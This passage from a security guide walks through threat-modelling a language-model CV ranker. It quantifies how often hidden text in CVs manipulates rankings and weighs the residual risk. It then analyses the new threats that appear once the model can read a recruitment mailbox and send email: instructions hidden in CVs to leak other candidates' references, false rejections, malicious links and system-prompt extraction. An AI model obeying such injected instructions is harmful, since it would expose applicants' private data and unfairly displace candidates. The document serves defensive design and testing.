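The comparison is affordable for 20,000 CVs a year. Zhang and colleagues' faster detector, which first checks features such as font size and colour, costs about $0.0001 per CV, or about $2 a year. Their more thorough one, which has a model compare images of the pages with the extracted text, costs $0.0134 per CV, or about $268 a year. Reviewing the flagged CVs takes additional time.

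These controls do little about visible persuasive text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. An applicant could polish a CV in the same way. Because good writing is not an attack, the employer has to consider this when it tests the ranker's accuracy and fairness.

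To test the controls, the employer adds hidden text to 200 trial CVs. Despite the controls, the text moves 10 of them into a top ten they would not otherwise have reached, an attack success rate of 5%. The true rate is uncertain and could be as high as about 9%.

| Situation | CVs with hidden text | Success rate | Manipulated rankings a year | At most 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 200 (1%) | 30% | 60 | No |
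| With controls | 200 (1%) | 5% | 10 | Yes |
| With controls, at the upper end of the test's uncertainty | 200 (1%) | 9% | 18 | Yes |
| With controls, after hidden text becomes more common | 600 (3%) | 5% | 30 | No |

The residual risk of ten manipulated rankings meets the criterion, even at the upper end of the test's uncertainty. A smaller test would not have been enough. If the employer had tried only 40 CVs and two had succeeded, the measured rate would also have been 5%, but the true rate could have been as high as 17%, or 34 manipulated rankings.

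The board member accepts the residual risk and records the conditions for reopening the decision. At a success rate of 5%, the employer reaches its limit when 2% of CVs contain hidden text. Of the roughly 1,670 CVs it receives each month, it would expect about 17 to contain hidden text at the current share and 33 at the limit. The recruiter therefore reports the number of CVs with hidden text each month, and the employer reviews the risk well before that number reaches 33.

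If the share rises to 3%, the employer cannot simply raise its limit to 30, because the harm to each displaced applicant is as serious as before. It could improve the controls until no more than 3.3% of attempts succeed, which would bring the number back to 20. If it can't, it could stop using the scores to decide whose CV a recruiter reads.

### When the CV ranker gains access to email

A year later, the employer wants the system to answer applicants' questions and send invitations. It plans to give the language model a tool that can read the recruitment mailbox and send email. The scoring would stay the same, but many of the earlier answers would change:

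| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who can supply input? | Applicants, through the web form | Anyone who knows the email address |
| What can the model read? | One CV at a time | The whole mailbox, including references and applicants' medical details |
| What can the output set in motion? | A recruiter's decision | Emails in the employer's name |
| Who sees the output? | The recruiter | Applicants and anyone else who receives an email |
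| What does an attacker learn from an attempt? | Usually only whether an invitation arrives, weeks later | The system's reply, within minutes |
| Who could be harmed? | Competing applicants | Everyone whose details are in the mailbox, and anyone who trusts the emails |

Data theft through hidden instructions is now a relevant threat because the tool gives the system access to other people's data and a way to send it out, both of which it lacked before. For example, an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the system to reply with the other candidates' references.

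Other threats that the employer had ruled out now apply too. An attacker could make the system send a false rejection to a rival, or an email with a malicious link from the employer's real address. Direct prompt injection becomes relevant because applicants can now write to the model directly. They could also ask it to reveal the scoring instructions and then tailor their CVs to match. Resource exhaustion was already on the list, but it could now also happen if the system and someone's automatic reply kept answering each other.

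The answers about training data and model theft stay the same, because the employer still trains no model.

The employer also has to repeat its test of hidden text in CVs. The 5% success rate came from attacks written in advance, but an applicant who gets a quick reply can now adjust the text and try again. If retrying raised the success rate to 15%, the employer would expect 30 manipulated rankings a year, even if only 1% of CVs contained hidden text.

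The old criterion does not cover data theft. A manipulated ranking usually displaces one person, while a single theft could expose thousands of applicants. The employer therefore adds a testable condition that no incoming message may cause the system to send one person's data to another.

#### Controls for the mailbox

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends denying an agent access to tools by default and granting only the permissions needed for the current task. One obvious restriction would be to allow emails only to applicants' registered addresses. This would stop the system from writing to strangers, but the attacker may be an applicant with a registered address, so the employer needs stronger controls:

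- **Access to one application at a time:** When the model handles an applicant's message, software outside the model gives it only that person's messages and CV. It then has no other applicant's data to reveal.
- **Fixed templates:** The model chooses from a few standard emails, and ordinary software fills in the name and date. It cannot add text, links or attachments.
- **Approval of important emails:** A recruiter approves every invitation and rejection, while confirmations of receipt go out automatically.
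- **A sending limit:** The system stops and alerts a recruiter if it sends more than 50 emails in an hour or more than three to the same person in a day.

The recruiter's approval would be weak protection on its own. Almost every application ends in an invitation or a rejection that needs approval, so a recruiter would handle about 80 per working day and soon stop reading them closely. The limits on what the model can read and write work regardless of how closely the recruiter reads.

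The employer could also avoid most of the new risk by not letting the model send anything. Ordinary software can confirm receipt of an application, and a recruiter can send the invitations. The model would then only draft answers to unusual questions. It should still have access to only one application at a time, because a recruiter might overlook another applicant's details in a draft.

The employer can't avoid the high-risk rules by describing the mailbox tool as a separate administrative aid. The European Commission treats linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, and applies this to agents too.

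Before launch, the employer fills a test mailbox with invented applicants' data and has testers try to obtain it by email and through CVs. The testers can read each reply and adapt their next attempt. If they obtain any data, the mailbox tool stays off until the employer has blocked the method they used. Even if they obtain none, the board member has to make a new decision, because the earlier acceptance covered a system that could not send email.
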